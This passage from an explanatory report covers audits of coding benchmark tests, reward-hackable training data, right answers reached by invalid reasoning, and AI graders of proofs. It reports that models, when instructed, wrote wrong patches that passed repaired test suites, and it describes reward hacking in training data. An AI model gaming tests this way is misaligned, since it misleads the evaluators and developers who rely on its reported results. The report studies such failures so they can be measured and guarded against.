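The repair did much less to stop wrong patches from passing. The engineers generally wrote no new tests, and Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks whose tests they found insufficient. Estimates of how many wrong patches pass the tests in such benchmarks vary widely.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, all from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard, and ran them against a larger test suite. To build the suite, they first had a language model write tests for code that the reference patch affects, including lines that earlier tests did not reach. The model then wrote slightly wrong variants of the reference patch and added tests to catch the variants that still passed. The new suite rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.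 Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that covered the main case but missed others.

Adding tests can also create the flaws that OpenAI complained about. A language model that sees the reference patch while writing tests may write ones that require incidental details of that patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found such requirements in 53, and revised or removed the offending tests before counting rejections. Excluding these 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. So 11% of the tasks account for 23% of the rejections, even after the revision. The original tests for these tasks may have been unusually weak, or the revised tests may still be too strict. Yu and colleagues report 53 out of 500 as a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, but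 Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of correct patches that the suite rejects.

A suite written in advance, however large, can test only for failures that its writers foresaw. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent read each passing patch, look for requirements it might violate, and write tests for them. A test counted only if the reference patch passed it and a second agent confirmed that the task description called for the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 passing patches on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one such test. On three of those benchmarks, the method used in *SWE-ABS* caught only 9.9% of the patches that this procedure had rejected.

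The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes Pro's tests look much weaker. They probably aren't. The same model, GPT-5.6, wrote the patches for both. On Verified, 195 of its 1,000 patches failed the official tests, and the audit found another 61 that were wrong but had passed. If all the failures were deserved, the official tests let through 61 of 256 wrong patches, or 24%. On Pro they let through 219 of 930, which is also 24%. As with LiveCodeBench and TACO, the difference lies in the share of sound work, which was 74% on Verified and 36% on Pro. (Some of the failures were undeserved, as OpenAI's audits show, and the true false-acceptance rates must be somewhat higher.)

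Developers use tests to choose training examples for models as well as to score benchmarks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited the training data of an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The data consists of records of an agent's work on programming tasks, and its makers kept only those in which the final patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches and compared their results with those of the reference patches. In 19.4% of cases, the results differed on an input that the issue describes. A language model reviewed these differences and classified 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong. After a second model reviewed the same differences, 6.4% of the patches were classified as wrong by both models and 10.5% by at least one. No person labelled any of the cases. The patches came from 12 of the 123 projects in the data, and Rajan did not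 pick the 12 at random. The same kind of audit put the share of wrong fixes in two other public training sets at 5.4% and 2.3%. Even a small share of rewarded errors could teach a model bad habits, but these audits did not test this.

| Audit | Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
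| Yao and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues, DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| Rajan, DeepSWE | 1,344 | 0.9% |
| Rajan, training data | 873 | 6.9% |

The two figures for DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark with tasks and tests written from scratch, differ by a factor of nearly fifty. Most of the gap seems to come from deciding which differences count as errors, since the audits seem to have found about the same amount of odd behaviour, though in different sets of patches. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12, dismissed 20 and left 15 undecided. The 12 confirmed errors make up 0.9% of all the patches, which Rajan describes as a lower bound.

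People also find it hard to judge whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study, PatchDiff, in which reviewers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference. The reviewers judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right, and could not decide about the other 51. Issues are often too vague to establish what the code should do in an unusual case. Many patches may be neither correct nor incorrect until someone makes the requirement more precise, so a single error rate for a test suite would depend on an unstated interpretation of the requirements.

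### Repairing a test suite

When an auditor finds a wrong patch that passes the existing tests, the obvious remedy is to add a test that fails on the wrong patch and passes on the reference patch. A computer can check both conditions by running the test. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, write such tests for 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed on it, so a suite that included them would have rejected the developers' own solution. Rajan rechecked six of the failures and found an ordinary bug in each test, such as a wrong import.

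Another language model judged whether each test would block the wrong patch it targeted. Running the tests could check 61 of its 92 "yes" verdicts, and only 31 of those, about half, were correct. In the run without a check on the reference patch, the model classified seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

These samples are small, and the later part of the audit went better. With the execution checks in place, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data. But checking a test against the reference only ensures that the test accepts the reference. A test that meets both conditions may still reject a third patch that solves the problem differently, as happened in the 53 tasks of *SWE-ABS*.

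A test suite repaired to reject every known wrong patch can still accept new ones. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write wrong patches that pass the tests, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The best system's 99.4% score is therefore the share of tasks on which it passed the tests, and the share it solved correctly could be lower. The share of wrong passes behind that score need not be 23%, though, because the systems that earned it were trying to solve the tasks.

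### What maintainers look for

A project's maintainers turn down patches that behave correctly but make the code harder to read, document or extend, because they have to do that work for years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with this kind of judgment.

In the first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and would have accepted none of them without further work. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers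 to complete a whole task. Four patches are too few to estimate how common these defects are, but the defects show what the developers' tests did not check.

The second study, METR (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such verdicts depend on the reviewer and the day, so METR expressed every approval rate as a percentage of that 68%. On this scale, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

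Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring a project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code. Some patches did not fix the issue at all, although they had passed the fail-to-pass tests. The study was lenient in that maintainers had to overlook missing tests, but it gave the models only one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the problems. The newest of the five was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026, so the proportion may be different for them.

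Maintainers also miss faults in code they approve. *Merged, Not Measured* measured 30 speed optimizations by AI agents that projects had accepted. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower, and 14 changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention. Reviewers read code for clarity and scope but don't necessarily run it, so review and tests catch partly different faults.

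### How to read a pass

A patch that passes has produced the expected results on the chosen inputs, in the environment where the tests ran, without breaking the older behaviour that the suite checks. Any further conclusion needs an error rate. The audits suggest that between 7.6% and 19.8% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified do not do what the issue asks, and about 29% on SWE-Bench Pro before its repair. For the models METR studied, around half of the passing patches could not be adopted by a project as they stood. No number of tests can show that a program is correct on an unlimited range of inputs, which would take a formal proof.

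These rates also depend on which model writes the code. Rajan gave two models the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and told both to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. The shares were 8.2% and 21.8% when Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue mentions. An error rate measured on a weaker model's patches may therefore be far too low for a stronger model that is looking for gaps in the tests.

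## Correct answers from invalid reasoning

Language models sometimes reach a right answer through invalid reasoning, like a student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions by what had gone wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding only correct final answers, then had it attempt 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed solutions had reached the right answer. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then labelled the solutions by hand and revised the list.

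### Six invalid routes

| Route | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Jumps to the answer ("miracle steps") | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
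| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the triangle with the largest area is | 18 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Adding one line fixes a missing check that x isn't zero, and the rest of the argument still holds. The coincidences and miracle steps, which make up a third of the 131 cases, are worse because they usually contain no argument that could be fixed.

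The answer format can allow a wrong result to produce the correct answer by coincidence. Some competition problems ask for m + n instead of the fraction m/n so that the answer is a whole number. A model that calculates a probability of 9/20 when the true value is 7/22 will still give the correct answer, 29.

Other coincidences come from the problem itself. In one problem, a process reflects a point, shifts it and reflects it again. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the model has to find where the point started. The model undid the three moves correctly but counted each move as a whole application, so it reversed the process only twice. Its answer was still right because two applications return every point to where it was, so six do too.

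### One solution step by step

A single solution can combine several of these flaws. One problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, such that for every n

fᵍ⁽ⁿ⁾⁺¹(n) + gᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾(n) = f(n + 1) − g(n + 1) + 1

A superscript here means repeated application, so f²(n) is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

The model first guesses f(n) = n and g(n) = n, sets n = 1, gets 2 = 1 and discards the pair. It then tries f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n and gets 4 = 2. Both rejections are valid, because a single failure rules a pair out. Under the heading "Try a different approach", the model then writes down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. Nothing earlier leads to this pair, and Mang and colleagues call its introduction a miracle step. The model tests the pair at n = 1, gets 2 = 2 and presents it as a solution. One success doesn't show that the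 equation holds for every n, although the full check is short, since both sides equal n + 1.

The hard part is to show that no other pair works. The model supposes another solution exists but considers only the case g(n) = 1, which reduces the equation to f²(n) + 1 = f(n + 1). It substitutes f(n) = n, misreads f²(n) as n², and gets n² + 1 = n + 1. It notes that this is not true for all n and concludes that f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 is the only solution.

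Mang and colleagues classify this slip as an error that does not affect the answer, and the last line is correct. But the model's algebra wrongly rules out the pair that the model then gives as its answer. If the model had followed its algebra, it would have given a different answer.

### Answers without working

To test whether the model needed to write out its reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it give only a final answer. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs, to collect its top 64 answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems whose solutions contained miracle steps and 63% for those whose solutions had other flaws.

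The researchers consider four explanations: easy problems, guessable answers, rough estimation and memorisation. The problems are unlikely to be too easy, because the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems on its first attempt even when allowed to reason. Blind guessing is also an unlikely explanation, since 64 different random integers would include a given AIME answer only 6.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that memorisation from the training data is probably a significant factor.

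Their candidate lists could also reflect estimation, though. For a problem whose answer is 540, the candidates included 480, 600, 840, 900, 960, 1,080 and 1,200. These look more like round-number guesses at the right kind of quantity than like a remembered answer, which would probably appear near the top of the list. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation. The annotators also found just 21 miracle steps, so the difference between 83% and 63% may come from only a few problems. Whether the model remembered the answer or estimated it, it could have reached it without the argument it wrote down.

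### How often it happens

Among 403 correct answers from the same model, the annotators found flawed reasoning behind 152, or 38%. For the combined answers of this model and a second one, trained on rubric scores instead of final answers, the rate was 14% on MATH500, 41% on the AIME, 45% on the AMC (the contest that leads to the AIME) and 53% on OlympiadBench. Harder benchmarks generally had higher rates. The AIME had a lower rate than the AMC despite being harder, but its figure comes from only 71 answers.

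To see whether stronger models make the same mistakes, Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. The annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. On one problem, Gemini and Claude noticed that a quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1, and asserted without proof that it repeats. The researchers selected these problems to provoke such errors, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary problems. The figure for o4-mini may also partly reflect its terse style, which left the annotators unsure whether it had worked out a missing step without writing it down.

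How often correct answers rest on invalid reasoning varies a great deal between models. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants judge the full solutions behind correct answers to recent contest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores on final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, a difference that could not be predicted from the answer scores. The researchers estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, so some of Gemini's 8% drop may come from valid proofs that a judge misread.

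In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of newer models, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found far fewer arguments that failed. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, after correcting 14 of the answer keys. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but in 22 of them the answer did not depend on it. Of these 22 errors, eight were in passages that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the result.

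That leaves two lucky answers, or 1.3%. One question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model argued that an amplitude goes down and answered "down". The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass, but the model hadn't argued that. The other question asked how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that the values come in identical pairs. The two values it treated as an identical pair are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so its count was correct.

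Better models explain only part of the difference between 38% and 1.3%. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false statements as errors, so omitted proofs and plausible but unsupported claims passed. Mang's annotators counted neglected preconditions, the most common flaw they found. If valid reasoning must include every essential step, some of the 130 solutions Yeadon and colleagues considered clean might not qualify. Such solutions are also hard to judge, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed ones.

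Contests that ask for proofs offer a different kind of comparison. MathArena, an evaluation platform run mainly from ETH Zurich, tested the same models on final-answer problems and on the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report these scores, among others:

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs |
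|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |

The problems in the two columns differ, so subtracting one score from the other does not give a rate of invalid reasoning. But the proof scores are spread over 51 points and the answer scores over only 20, so models with similar answer scores can differ greatly in what they can prove. Proof scores have also risen quickly. The best model available before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on its proofs, and a year later GPT-5.5 got nearly full marks. For the strongest models, the gap between answer and proof scores on contest problems is now small.

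Models that score well on answers may still do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of proof. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a small logical language that a program can check. On one task o4-mini succeeded 6% of the time, although it had reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME. Some of that difference must come from the unfamiliar notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation, so an invalid step doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't recognize the error.

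### When a right answer is evidence of sound reasoning

A right answer to a long problem with thousands of possible answers is hard to reach by luck, so it is real evidence that the reasoning was sound. The earlier formula for the share of accepted work that is sound gives the strength of this evidence, if p is now the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and a and b are the chances that valid and invalid reasoning yield the right answer. In terms of odds,

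odds of valid reasoning after a right answer = p / (1 − p) × a / b

So the strength of the evidence is the ratio a/b. In the physics study, every solution without a false step had the right answer, and so did 24 of the 107 solutions with one. That makes a 100% and b 22%, so a right answer multiplied the odds of error-free reasoning by about 4.5. If a solution counts as flawed only when its argument for the answer fails, b is 2 out of 85 and the factor is over 40. This is about as favourable a case as one could hope for, because the models were strong and Yeadon and colleagues had excluded multiple-choice questions and questions that required only factual recall.

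For older models on easier problems, a right answer was much weaker evidence of valid reasoning. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined solutions to grade-school problems that contained at least one invalid step. When every step was still relevant and followed on from the last, 52% of these solutions reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. Even if every valid solution reached the right answer, getting one would multiply the odds of valid reasoning by only about two relative to the first kind of invalid solution, and about four relative to the second. The sample was only about 50 solutions.

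The next table shows the probability that a right answer came from valid reasoning, assuming that valid reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time.

| How often invalid reasoning gives the right answer | If half of all attempts are valid | If one attempt in 20 is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (open-ended answer, rarely hit by accident) | 98% | 70% |
| 25% (random choice among four options) | 78% | 16% |
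| 50% (answer often remembered or guessable from a pattern) | 64% | 9% |

A large answer space protects only against blind guessing. A model can still remember the answer or infer it from a pattern in the first few cases. The risk is highest with a well-known hard problem, which the model may have seen but can't prove, because p is then low and b is high. New problems are safer, which is one reason MathArena now takes its questions from recent research papers.

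It also helps if a model admits when it is guessing. Models rarely did this in 2025. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in *The Open Proof Corpus*, the model admitted in only 114 that it could not solve the problem. By August 2026, according to Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers on a set of research questions as guesses. An overseer who set aside every answer labelled as a guess would have removed all the wrong ones. The absence of that label is good evidence for the remaining answers, but it doesn't establish that the arguments behind them were complete.

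A correct answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning when it was picked from many samples. Researchers often report Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts has the right answer. More attempts do not change the odds for any single attempt, but they add right answers on problems where the model almost never reasons validly. On the 2024 AIME, Mang and colleagues measured a Pass@1024 of about 58% for their small model. When they counted only right answers whose reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged valid, the figure was 26.7%, and it had nearly stopped rising after 64 attempts.

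The 58% is even less impressive than it looks, because a program that picked integers from 0 to 999 at random would match a given AIME answer at least once in 1,024 tries with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. One correct answer in that many attempts is therefore not evidence of reasoning.

The 26.7% is also uncertain because Gemini graded strictly. It rejected 93 of 555 solutions that people had accepted, and accepted 9 of 304 that people had rejected. It may therefore have denied the model credit for some problems on which valid solutions were rare, but a thousand attempts at each problem also gave it many chances to accept an invalid solution. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern with human graders, as a gap between automatic and manual grading remained regardless of the number of samples. It also found more false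 acceptances on problems beyond a model's ability.

### Does training on answers improve the reasoning?

If right answers are evidence of sound reasoning, rewarding them should also reward sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalised this as a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They analysed a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

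With p, a and b as before, valid attempts score a on average, invalid ones score b, and the whole group scores pa + (1 − p)b. Valid attempts therefore score (1 − p)(a − b) above the group average, and invalid ones score p(a − b) below it. If a is greater than b, training makes valid reasoning more common, even though the reward is computed without checking the reasoning.

Wen and colleagues also compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The original model caught up with the trained one given enough attempts when only the answers were graded. The trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts when the reasoning also had to be correct. An eight-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. This evidence is weaker than the theorem because the grading model may not assess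 the reasoning independently of the answer.

The theorem has its own weakness because it compares averages. Suppose 30% of attempts reason validly and are right 80% of the time, 10% recall the answer and are right 95% of the time, and 60% are muddled and right 5% of the time. The invalid attempts are right about 18% of the time overall, so a is well above b and the theorem applies. But valid attempts exceed the group's average of 36.5% by 43.5 points, while recalled answers exceed it by 58.5, so training will strengthen recall even more than reasoning. Once training has eliminated the muddled attempts, recall is the only invalid route left. Then b is 95%, which is higher than a, and the theorem's condition no longer holds.

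Wen and colleagues accept that the condition can fail and that training may then reinforce a bias that happens to produce right answers. When they repeated the training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. On the hard questions, though, it rose more slowly than the share of right answers. After 180 steps, the model got almost every answer right on the easy questions, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

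## How AI graders score steps and whole proofs

Rewarding final answers improves a model's reasoning only indirectly, so developers also build AI systems that grade the reasoning. A step scorer gives each step of a solution a score. Other AI graders read a complete proof and give it a single verdict or mark.

### Scoring one step at a time

A step scorer needs a solution divided into steps, and the division is often crude. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split solutions at blank lines, so a step can be a single subtraction or a whole proof by induction. The scorer is a language model modified to output a number between 0 and 1 for each step and trained on labeled steps.

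To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores. Multiplying them gives the probability that every step is right, provided that the scores are accurate probabilities and independent of each other. Taking the minimum rates a solution by its weakest step. Suppose one solution has twelve steps that each score 0.95, and another has three steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60. The product favours the short solution (0.59 against 0.54) despite its low-scoring step, because each extra step in the long solution lowers the product. The minimum favours the long solution (0.95 against 0.60), but it ignores how many steps are doubtful. The short solution would still get 0.60 if all three of its steps scored 0.60.

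People wrote the roughly 800,000 step labels in PRM800K, the dataset used to train the step scorer of Lightman and colleagues. Because human labeling is expensive, the 2023 dataset Math-Shepherd uses computed labels instead. A model continues the solution several times from the step in question, and a program compares the final answers with the answer key. Zhang and colleagues used the same method with eight continuations per step. Their "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and their "hard" label is "correct" if at least one does.

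### Reaching the answer from a bad step

A label made from continuations records whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. When the student cancels the sixes in 16/64, the result is 1/4, so the continuations will end in the right answer and the step gets a perfect label. The same move on 16/65 gives 1/5, and the step gets a bad label unless a continuation starts again and corrects the mistake.

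*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that continuations sometimes repair a mistake. The faulty step then counts as correct. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing the mistake, at least one of eight will do so 57% of the time. On hard problems, a valid step can be labeled incorrect because every continuation fails. If a model can finish the problem from a valid step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time.

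More sampling doesn't solve this. With 64 continuations, the valid step in this example would get the right label 96% of the time, but the faulty step would almost always be labeled correct too. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that continuation labels differed considerably from human ones regardless of the number of samples or the strength of the model. According to *SCAN* (2025), a scorer trained on continuation labels learns to predict the continuing model's chance of success. This prediction can help decide which partial solution is worth continuing, but it can't certify that the steps so far are valid.

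Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on labels from four sources. They tested the resulting scorers on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark in which a system must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. They also had each scorer choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven other datasets, and counted how often the chosen solution had the right answer.

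| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| An AI grader | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, even though it had the smallest dataset. The scorers were almost equally good at choosing right answers, and none of them beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%. A developer who looked only at the last column would have picked the wrong scorer for finding errors. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that existing scorers often gave their lowest score to the step that states the final answer, which suggests that they had partly come to score the answer rather than the reasoning.

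The results also depended on how hard the problems were. On grade-school problems, which a competent model rarely fails to finish, the scorer trained on the larger set of continuation labels did better than the one trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On the hardest olympiad problems it did much worse (19.8 against 44.3) and passed only about half of the correct solutions. This fits the second kind of labelling error, in which valid steps are marked wrong because the model cannot finish the problem.

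### Step-level benchmarks in late 2026

ProcessBench no longer separates strong systems from weak ones. In October 2026, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues) used five benchmarks to test GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and small models trained for the study. The small model in the table is Qwen3-4B, trained on the human labels of PRM800K.

| Benchmark | What the system must get right | Small model | Four commercial models |
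|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | First wrong step in a short solution | 83.0 | 79.8–84.9 |
| PRMBench | First wrong step, across particular kinds of error | 43.3 | 47.1–48.6 |
| LeanPRM-Bench | The label of every step in a proof | 60.3 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | Whether a difficult solution contains an error | 63.1 | 81.0–86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Whether an olympiad proof is fully correct | 57.0 | 80.7–85.4 |

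Skill at finding errors in short solutions evidently does not carry over to long proofs. The small model performs about as well as the commercial ones on ProcessBench, but on olympiad proofs it scores barely above 50, the score expected from random guessing. It accepted about 79% of those proofs, although human graders considered only 30% fully correct. Even if it accepted every correct proof, it must also have accepted at least 70% of the incorrect ones.

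Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to label their own benchmark. A Claude model wrote each proof as a series of ordinary-language sentences, each paired with a formal version, without feedback from Lean. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. After a second model sorted out failures that came only from the formal wording, the researchers labelled the steps before the first failure correct and the rest incorrect. Training Qwen3-4B on these labels instead of PRM800K raised its score on IMO-GradingBench from 57.0 to 66.4. Its ProcessBench score fell from 83.0 to 74.9, probably because ProcessBench's labels allow a missing justification that does not affect the solution's validity, and the Lean labels do not.

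Lean checks only the formal version of a step, so it can reject a step whose informal version is correct. Claude Opus 5 reviewed some of the rejected steps without seeing their labels. In each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps to be correct and justified. If that rate held for all 100 incorrect proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, a perfect grader would score about 78% on the 200 proofs, roughly the same as the best models.

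All four commercial models disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 proofs, and in at least one case two of them seem to have been right. The problem gives 1,985 distinct whole numbers with no prime factor above 25 and asks for a proof that four of them multiply to a perfect fourth power. Step 5 pairs off numbers whose product is a square and correctly argues that a set of n numbers contains at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs. Step 6 then counts the square roots of these products as if every pair had a different one. But 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 are both 16, so two pairs can share the root 4. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked step 6 as the first error. The benchmark places the first error at step 5 because Lean rejected the formal version of that step, which counted roots instead of pairs.

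Another proof in the benchmark shows a limit of step scoring in general. It has nineteen steps, none of them false, and stops before it reaches the conclusion. All four commercial models accepted every step. The benchmark's convention is to count the last step of an unfinished argument as wrong, but this is a workaround, since the fault is in the missing steps. Valid reasoning also requires that no essential step is missing, which a grader can judge only by considering the whole proof.

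### Marking a complete proof

A grader of complete proofs needs at least the problem and the proof. Developers may also supply a reference solution, or a marking scheme that lists the points for each partial result and the deductions for common faults. Some graders return pass or fail, and others return a mark from 0 to 7, the usual scale at mathematical olympiads.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these choices reduce error. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions, one per problem from each of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini drafted the marking schemes. Experts then marked the solutions from 0 to 7, using the schemes as guides and giving credit for valid alternative approaches. When two experts marked the same solution, their marks were within a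 point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The choice of grading model affected accuracy most. With both a reference solution and a marking scheme, GPT-4o's marks were off by 2.2 points on average and o3's by just under one. Providing the reference solution and marking scheme had the second-largest effect, as o3's results show.

| Material given to o3 with the problem and proof | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
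|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without either, o3 was generous mainly to bad proofs, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave one solution to a Putnam problem 7 out of 7 and called it "essentially correct". With the extra material, it gave the same solution 1, because the proof relies on an inequality that fails for some values. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements of this sort, and in 80% of them the proof looked sophisticated but contained a fundamental logical error.

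The final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both kinds of material and takes the median mark. This lowered the average error to 0.93, from 0.98 for a typical single run, and put 77.7% of marks within a point of the experts'. More elaborate procedures were less useful. For instance, having the model list errors before assigning a mark helped the weaker o4-mini but made o3 worse.

Finer-grained scores also help in choosing among proofs. When o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, the proofs ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points, while always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A version of o3 that graded only pass or fail picked proofs averaging 2.48, because it could not rank the proofs it passed.

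ProofGrader scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. To find out why, Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions where its scores were furthest off. Some of the undeserved marks went to solutions that resembled the marking scheme in structure but made a false central claim. In another case, R1's whole proof depended on the false claim that a certain expression is never negative. ProofGrader treated this as a missing justification and gave partial credit. It was too harsh on solutions that began with a failed attempt and then restarted with a correct proof, since it deducted marks for the abandoned part. It also heavily penalised a mostly sound geometry proof for one mislabelled point.

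The average error of 0.93 may not hold for other marking schemes or other sets of proofs. When the researchers replaced the marking schemes with new ones written by the same model from the same instructions, o3's single-run error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Part of ProofGrader's accuracy therefore comes from using the same schemes as the experts it is measured against. On proofs by two much smaller models, its error was only 0.43, because about 70% of those proofs deserved zero, and such proofs are easy to recognize.

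A grader's average error in points also doesn't measure how often it accepts an invalid proof. A proof worth 6 points may lack something essential, even though it is only one point below a proof worth 7.

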